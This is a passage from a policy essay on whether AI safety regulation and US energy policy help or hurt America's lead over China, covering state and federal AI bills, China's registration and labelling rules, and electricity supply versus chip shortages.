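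Chip sales make a much bigger difference. Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips. By the formula above, falling from ten times to twice as much would use up 70 per cent of the lead. Alexander points out that Sacks, a leading opponent of safety rules, also worked to loosen export controls, although someone mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would worry about chips first.

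Some safety rules might lengthen the US lead. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. A company that has to describe its security in public will probably take it more seriously, though disclosure alone doesn't secure a data centre. If a Chinese theft would wipe out a six-month lead, rules that shorten that lead by two days would need to make such a theft about one percentage point less likely to make up for the delay. Nobody has measured whether they reduce the risk by that much.

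### China's own rules

Chinese developers also work under rules like these, though the race argument often assumes they don't. China required AI companies to register before any American state regulated frontier models. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require a company to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 such services.

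Under a 2024 technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, many political, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible notice and a hidden marker in the file. Social media platforms have to look for the markers and warn their users.

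| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | China's registration and labelling rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 and September 2025 |
| Who must comply | Frontier developers, mainly the largest | The largest frontier developers | Public AI services in mainland China, and platforms that carry AI content |
| Before release | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish a safety framework | Pass a security assessment and register |
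| After release | Report serious incidents within 15 days | Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Label AI content and remove illegal content |
| Main worry | Catastrophes | Catastrophes | Forbidden political content, fraud, privacy and discrimination |

In China, an AI service needs the regulator's acceptance before it opens to the public, while neither state law requires anyone's permission. China's rules are therefore stricter in the way that American companies complain about most. Chinese labs have still stayed within months of American ones, so registering models and testing them before release can't be fatal to a country's AI industry.

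Chinese labs might still have done better without the rules. The measures also exempt models that a company uses only for its own research, so the labs can keep developing while they wait. Chinese officials can relax a rule in weeks if it gets in the way, which is much harder for an American legislature. Testing a model for forbidden political opinions also does little to show whether it can build a weapon. China does regulate AI, though American companies could fairly say that its rules protect the Communist Party more than the public.

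### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doesn't dispute that there is a race, but he questions whether giving up regulation would make a country safer. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and says this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that moving faster brings more security than oversight does.

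Against the first, he points out that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months, so a country would be giving up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappeared. Percentage gaps are a poor measure, but the lead in months is short too. His point stands unless AI progress speeds up so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive.

On the second assumption, Abiri says that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. Most of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation, where a review of many studies found generally small effects on competitiveness. He overstates the case when he says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". Tesla did earn a lot by selling emissions credits to other carmakers, but both companies also benefited from subsidies, good engineers and cheaper batteries.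 Whether AI rules work the same way is still mostly a guess.

His case against the third assumption is the strongest. Deregulation leaves a country more exposed to hacking and mass-produced disinformation in the near term, then to biological weapons that small groups could make with AI's help, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. If each government removes its safeguards because it fears the other will, both face more of these dangers and neither gets ahead. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of zero-sum contests, applied to regulation.

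Abiri's conclusion depends on which rules a government gives up. Dropping a requirement to screen orders for dangerous DNA would make America less safe and barely speed up its AI labs, while letting labs file a report in one format instead of five might speed them up without making America less safe. His argument works well against general deregulation but can't settle whether any particular rule is worth keeping.

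### The best case for lighter rules

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. Most never became law, but a company that sells nationwide has to follow the ones that did. According to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, supporters of a single federal standard say it would reduce this fragmentation.

The big developers can cope with differing state rules fairly easily. If California wants an incident report in 15 days and New York wants one in 72 hours, OpenAI can send both within 72 hours. The rules conflict only when one state forbids what another demands. But if ten states each made companies that sell hiring software pay for a yearly assessment costing $20,000, a start-up with 12 employees would owe $200,000 a year and might stop selling in those states.

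Alexander accepts much of this. His estimate covers only rules for the companies that train the largest models, and he thinks rules for the people who use AI could do real harm. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as legislators first passed it, would have required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for important decisions to carry out yearly assessments, notify the people affected and let them appeal. Some would have decided AI wasn't worth the trouble. American compute can't make up for that, and China's government is concentrating on this kind of everyday use. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain power by spreading a technology widely, a law that deters a thousand hospitals from using AI could matter more than one that delays the next frontier model by a week.

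Rules can also delay products. Following a dispute with privacy regulators, Meta brought its AI assistant to the European Union in March 2025, about a year after it became widely available in the United States. Europeans had other chatbots in the meantime, so the delay probably did them little harm. The harm would be greater if regulators held back every leading product for a year.

Alexander's estimate also doesn't cover rules proposed after he made it. He acknowledged that future safety laws might be strict enough to slow American AI substantially, and he expected that to matter most in the 2030s, when China might have solved its chip shortage. Members of Congress proposed stricter rules within about a year of his estimate.

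### Federal bills in December 2026

The first serious bipartisan proposal of 2026 was a compromise on state laws. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) says the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan drew much criticism for this. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) says the sponsors moved the parts about frontier models into a separate bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which called for audits and transparency reports.

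Progress then slowed. Trump still opposed regulation, and in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress. By the end of that month, talks between Republican and Democratic senators had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

By 4 December, Congress had passed none of the three main bills, which Hashim and colleagues compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

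| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Government safety standards, and liability for what models do to others |
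| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |

The MONITOR Act would require the kind of approvals that Altman called disastrous in 2025. But Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law, which makes it harder for the administration to argue that approvals would make the US lose the race.

The SAFE AI Act could cost much more than Alexander's 2 per cent. It would have evaluators test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. If AI does much of a lab's research, waiting a month for an internal test could slow the research itself. The regulator could also limit how fast models improve. If a limit halved the speed of American progress while Chinese labs kept moving at what had been the same speed, a six-month American lead would disappear in a year. If Chinese labs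 slowed by a quarter because they had less to copy, the lead would last two years. It is reasonable to fear that rules of this kind would make America fall behind China.

Opponents of AI regulation continue to cite China as a reason against it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote this year that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, Doug Kelly, the head of the American Edge Project, accused lawmakers like Sanders of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Transformer quotes both. Kelly's accusation concerns who benefits from regulation, and even if true, it would not show whether a given rule works.

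Supporters of the bills tend to talk about leadership or danger. Obernolte and Trahan presented their June draft as a way to protect Americans while the country stayed in the lead (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, begins with the need to oversee the "most dangerous" AI development. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, has urged his party to offer voters safeguards that still let America move fast.

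Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits on the pace of development would begin in July 2028. A superhuman AI researcher, which the AI Futures Project expects in 2027, would probably arrive before then.

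## The race as a reason for more power generation

The Trump administration has also used the race with China to argue for more power plants. The argument is that AI models need compute, which needs electricity, and that China is adding electricity much faster than the United States, so America must build more or lose. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said in a floor speech that "energy is the ammunition" in the AI arms race.

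The premises of this argument are true, but its conclusion follows only if a shortage of electricity, rather than of chips, is holding back American AI.

A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A plant that produces 1 GW all year generates 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. Capacity is the most a plant can produce at one moment, and many plants produce much less than that on average.

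### The energy emergency

Doug Burgum, Trump's interior secretary, warned at his confirmation hearing on 16 January 2025 that America could lose the AI competition without more "always-on" power, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Needs More Electricity to Win AI Race, Says Trump Energy Czar* (2025). Four days later Trump declared a national energy emergency.

The White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025), which declared a national energy emergency, directs agencies to speed up energy projects by using emergency powers, including those in the laws that protect wetlands and endangered species. It says that America needs reliable electricity to stay at the forefront of technology, but it never mentions AI or China, and it says more about high prices and hostile foreigners.

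Burgum presented AI as a main reason for the emergency in a speech that May. Wegmann's *Doug Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race 'Controls The World'*, a report for RealClearPolitics, quotes him saying that Trump had acted "in large part" to have enough power "to be able to win the AI arms race with China". Burgum added that whoever controlled "the manufacture of intelligence" would control the world. The day before, he had told a House committee that the administration saw an Iranian nuclear weapon and losing the AI race as the top two existential threats. He said America would have plenty of time for climate change if it dealt with those two.

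Burgum had already given this reason at his hearing, so he didn't invent it afterwards. But the order's wording and Trump's campaign promises of cheaper fuel suggest that AI was one of several motives.

### What the government did next

On 8 April 2025 Trump signed orders to support coal. One directed agencies to look for places where coal plants could supply AI data centres. Another, citing demand from AI, directed the Energy Department to keep plants open if the grid needed them. Later that month, the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for fossil fuel and mining projects, according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*.

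The Energy Department then used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it order a plant to run during an emergency. In May it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before the owner planned to close it. It issued a similar order for an oil and gas plant in Pennsylvania. Each order lasts at most 90 days, but the department kept renewing them. The consumer group Public Citizen had predicted that the administration would use this power to prop up coal and gas plants.

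The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for keeping existing power plants open, getting more out of existing transmission lines and giving priority to sources that can run at any hour. Trump signed an order the same day to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and for the gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment that would power them.

AI companies also wanted help expanding the power supply. Anthropic told the government that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. In October 2025 OpenAI warned of an "electron gap" with China and asked the United States to build 100 GW of new capacity a year. In November Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, partly because its energy was cheaper. He softened the prediction within hours.

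In February 2026 Brian Babin, who chairs the House science committee, opened a hearing on data centre permits by praising China for planning its computing and its power supply together. By then rising electricity bills had become a political problem. According to Fox, Trump announced a pledge in his State of the Union address under which technology companies would cover AI's power costs.

### How much power each country is adding

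China generated more than 10,000 TWh of electricity in 2025, compared with roughly 4,400 TWh in the United States. The gap in new construction was much wider.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity added in 2024 | About 50 GW | 429 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | 543 GW |
| Spare capacity above peak demand | About 15% | 80–100% |

The 2025 figures come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) and The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). China's 2024 total comes from Caroline Wang, an energy analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. The spare capacity figures come from David Fishman, an expert on China's power industry whom Fortune (2025) interviewed. Fishman says Chinese planners see AI data centres as a way to "soak up oversupply".

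A tenfold lead in new capacity overstates the difference, because 434 GW of China's 2025 total was wind and solar. According to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026), wind and solar made up 47.3 per cent of Chinese capacity but produced 22 per cent of the electricity. Chinese panels and turbines therefore run at about 16 per cent of their maximum output on average, so the 434 GW should average around 70 GW over a year. China also added about 109 GW from other sources, mostly coal and gas, which can run at night.

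China's electricity use grew by about 500 TWh in 2025, more than most forecasters expect American data centres to add to demand by 2030.

### What AI will need

American data centres used between 177 and 192 TWh in 2024, or 4 to 5 per cent of the country's electricity, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). EPRI, a research institute funded largely by power companies, estimates that AI accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of data centre use. The table compares its forecast for 2030 with the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026). Dividing the terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives the average power in gigawatts.

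| | Electricity used in a year | Average power | Share of US electricity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 (EPRI) | 177–192 TWh | 20–22 GW | 4–5% |
| 2030, Berkeley's central forecast | 649 TWh | 74 GW | 11.8% |
| 2030, Berkeley's range | 521–843 TWh | 59–96 GW | 9.5–15.3% |
| 2030, EPRI's range | 380–790 TWh | 43–90 GW | 9–17% |

In Berkeley's central forecast, data centres need 53 GW more in 2030 than in 2024, or about 9 GW more each year. Other customers also want more power, and EPRI expects total American demand to grow by 2 to 3.6 per cent a year, which is 10 to 18 GW on top of today's average of about 500 GW.

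Developers planned to add a record 86 GW in 2026. Energy Central's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) breaks this down into 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas. If solar farms run at 24 per cent of capacity on average, wind farms at 34 per cent and gas plants at 60 per cent, these projects would supply an average of about 18 GW over the year, excluding batteries, which only store electricity. That would just cover EPRI's highest case if developers finish on time and few old plants close. Even then, the power might not be available on a hot evening or near the data centres.

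AI could need more than this. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that American AI data centres alone could demand 100 GW by 2030 if current trends continue. But the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, thinks that shortages of chips and equipment have made the fastest growth less likely (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

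Forecasts like these have been badly wrong before. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, according to the energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025). Lovins fears that companies will waste more than $100 billion on power plants and data centres that nobody needs. The new forecasts are based on better evidence, because Berkeley counts planned shipments of equipment and EPRI counts construction projects, but estimates of demand after 2030 rely much more on guesswork.

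### Power or chips?

The best evidence that power is the limit comes from companies trying to connect data centres to the grid. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, they wait up to seven years, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation because of a shortage of power hardware, including transformers that now take four or five years to arrive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that he had chips he couldn't plug in.

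New power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. According to the website Live in the Future, the median time from requesting a connection to starting operation has risen from under two years to more than four, and developers finish only 13 per cent of the projects in the queue.

These are mostly problems with connecting to the grid rather than with generating power. A grid can have plenty of power in total and still lack a line or substation where a company wants to build. A new coal plant in Wyoming would not help a data centre in Virginia that is waiting for a transformer. The magazine Works in Progress also argues that connecting to the grid is the real constraint.

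A December 2025 article in Epoch AI's research collection *AI energy use* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, given in Ostrovsky's July 2026 guide, is that power is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to get the power somehow.

OpenAI's Stargate project illustrates how much less electricity costs than chips and buildings. Its budget is $500 billion for a little over 9 GW, or about $55 billion per gigawatt. If the chips and buildings last five years, they cost about $11 billion a year per gigawatt. A gigawatt of electricity for a year, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $600 million, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total yearly cost by only about 5 per cent.

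Companies can therefore pay for expensive shortcuts, such as generating their own power. Elon Musk's xAI installed its own gas turbines and opened a 140 MW data centre in 122 days. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of gas plants at data centre sites by 2030, mostly in the United States. For reliable power, such a site needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Gas turbines are also scarce.

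A cheaper solution would be for data centres to use less power at busy times. Utilities build enough plants for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so much of the grid sits idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if data centres cut their yearly use by 0.25 per cent, all of it at peak times, the existing grid would have room for another 76 GW of demand. That cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Cutting power isn't easy, especially in the middle of a training run, but a 22-hour delay wouldn't decide a race between countries.

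Chips are scarce almost everywhere. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the price of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose by about 30 per cent within months because customers couldn't get newer ones. If electricity were the tighter limit, owners would replace old chips with new ones that do more work with the same power, and the old ones would get cheaper.

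Chips probably limit the total amount of American AI today, while the grid limits where and how soon particular data centres can open. Power could become the limit on the total within two years. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) summarises a model by Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov in which chips were the constraint in 2024 and power becomes the constraint by 2028. Power lines and plants take years to build, so it makes sense to start before power runs short.

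### Whether China's power would win it the race

The American bottleneck in AI is a lack of power, according to a Chinese analysis by Weijin Research that the newsletter ruima (2025) translated. China also needs huge amounts of electricity for AI, but it has so much spare capacity, and is adding so much more, that it is very unlikely to run short.

China has enough electricity but is short of chips, with perhaps a seventh of America's computing capacity. Cheap electricity can make less efficient chips practical for Chinese companies. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which went on sale in 2025, had nearly twice the computing performance of Nvidia's comparable system but used about four times as much power. But electricity can't make up for chips that Huawei is unable to produce, so China's power advantage would matter most if Washington let it buy large numbers of American chips.

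If American companies can't get power at home, they can also build data centres in other countries. RAND (2025) warned of this, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states are offering energy and money to attract developers. Training a model in Abu Dhabi doesn't mean an American company has lost to China, but the United States would give up jobs, tax revenue and some control over the machines. The Gulf is also a risky location, since the IEA reports that data centres in conflict zones have come under attack.

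### Wind and solar

If the United States urgently needs electricity to beat China, it should seek it from every source that can deliver soon. The emergency order's definition of energy includes oil, gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat and flowing water, but not wind or sunlight. In July 2025 Trump signed a law that ended the main tax credits for wind and solar projects unless they started construction within a year or entered service by the end of 2027. The next month, the Interior Department halted work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm that was about 80 per cent complete. A judge let construction resume in September.

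Burgum's defence is that data centres run day and night, while "the wind doesn't blow 24 hours a day". Supplying 1 GW around the clock from solar alone would take more than 4 GW of panels, plus enough batteries to last all night, and most grid batteries run down after a few hours. A government could reasonably want more gas and nuclear power for this reason. But this doesn't justify stopping a nearly finished wind farm, because doing so doesn't get a gas plant built any sooner.

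Solar, batteries and wind made up 93 per cent of the capacity developers planned for 2026, and gas only 7 per cent. If solar, batteries and wind are held back, gas can't easily replace them, because orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025 and manufacturers are struggling to keep up. Climate Power's *Trump’s Plan to Sabotage America’s AI Race* says that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all urged Republicans to keep the clean energy credits. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, but the companies' position is telling because they need the electricity.

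When a reporter asked the Interior Department why it was cancelling clean energy projects if winning the race depended on power, a spokesperson called the questions "sensational and ill-informed" and didn't answer them, according to E&E News' *Burgum*. The simplest explanation is that the administration already preferred fossil fuels and the race gave it a new reason to support them. That doesn't make its help for nuclear power or its faster permits a mistake. The restrictions haven't prevented a record year of construction, although some developers were probably hurrying to qualify for the credits, and fewer projects may follow.

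Another weakness of the administration's policy is that outbuilding China depends partly on Chinese equipment. NYU DRI notes that China is the largest producer of the transformers and switchgear that connect data centres to the grid. Building more power plants would increase that dependence unless America made more of the equipment itself.

### Who pays

A data centre can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 TWh, so its grid costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that buys another 2 TWh without needing new equipment would reduce this to 8.3 cents. If the utility had to spend an extra $400 million a year to serve the data centre, and divided that cost among all its customers, the charge would rise to 11.7 cents.

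Growing demand for power seems to have lowered prices in some places and raised them in others. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory which found that states where demand grew tended to have lower average prices. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price increases than the rest of the country between 2020 and 2025. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise, or 19 percentage points, to data centres. Some analysts blame the grid operator's forecasts instead, since prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres.

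Technology companies can prevent most of this by paying for the lines and plants they need. Trump has asked them to pledge to do so, but a pledge doesn't set electricity rates. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission began investigating whether regional grids divide the cost of upgrades fairly (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

Keeping old plants open also costs money. The Campbell plant's owner reported net costs of about $80 million in roughly the first four months of the emergency orders, and federal regulators let it recover them from customers across much of the Midwest. Those customers are paying for a policy the government justifies partly by AI, whether or not they live near a data centre.

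Some neighbours also get dirtier air. After xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, reportedly without pollution controls, researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. Data centres' effect on the climate is still small, at less than 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, though a lasting shift to gas would increase that share.

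### Local opposition and a moratorium

People near proposed data centres object to noise, water use and the loss of land as well as higher bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. In December 2025, more than 200 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for one too.

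A county that turns down a data centre has almost no effect on the race, because the developer can usually build elsewhere. But if a long national moratorium stopped American computing power from growing while China's doubled every year, a sevenfold American lead would disappear in just under three years. American companies could slow this by building abroad, and the chip shortage would hold China back. The warning about losing to China has some merit as an argument against such a moratorium, though supporters may think the delay is worth it, especially if they fear AI itself.

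The race is a much weaker reason to oppose ordinary conditions on construction. Requiring a developer to pay for its own substation, fit pollution controls or reduce its demand at peak times would add little to a bill of $55 billion per gigawatt. Such rules might speed up building by giving neighbours less reason to object.

### Is China behind the opposition?

Some supporters of data centres say China is encouraging the opposition. In an opinion column, Bob McEwen, a Republican former congressman from Ohio, cites OpenAI's disclosure that China was likely behind an online campaign about AI that promoted the claim that data centres were raising household electricity bills. McEwen also notes that the American Energy Institute, the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future have raised questions about foreign money. Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee have asked the FBI for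 a briefing.

The accusation is plausible. China's government has run covert social media campaigns on other divisive American issues, and it would benefit if America built fewer data centres. OpenAI can see how people use its models, so it is well placed to notice an operation that uses them to write posts. But OpenAI also wants to build data centres, and the three groups aren't neutral either. Fox Business' *To win the AI race, US needs more than brainpower* describes a study in which Power the Future argued that America needs more energy to win the race. The bitcoin industry also runs computing centres that use a lot of electricity.

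Even if China ran the campaign, that wouldn't show it changed many minds. Investigators would need to find that large numbers of Americans saw the posts, or that Chinese money reached the groups that fight data centres at local meetings. McEwen offers no figures for either, and writes only that foreign actors "may" see an opportunity. He also accepts that residents' concerns about electricity, water and land deserve serious answers.

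Even without Chinese influence, Americans had reasons to oppose data centres that they could observe themselves, such as electricity bills in Ohio and turbines in Memphis. Chinese accounts may have exaggerated how much data centres add to bills, but the independent monitor's figures show that the complaint has some basis. Regulators can use the utility's financial records to determine whether a data centre raises bills, regardless of who first made the claim.
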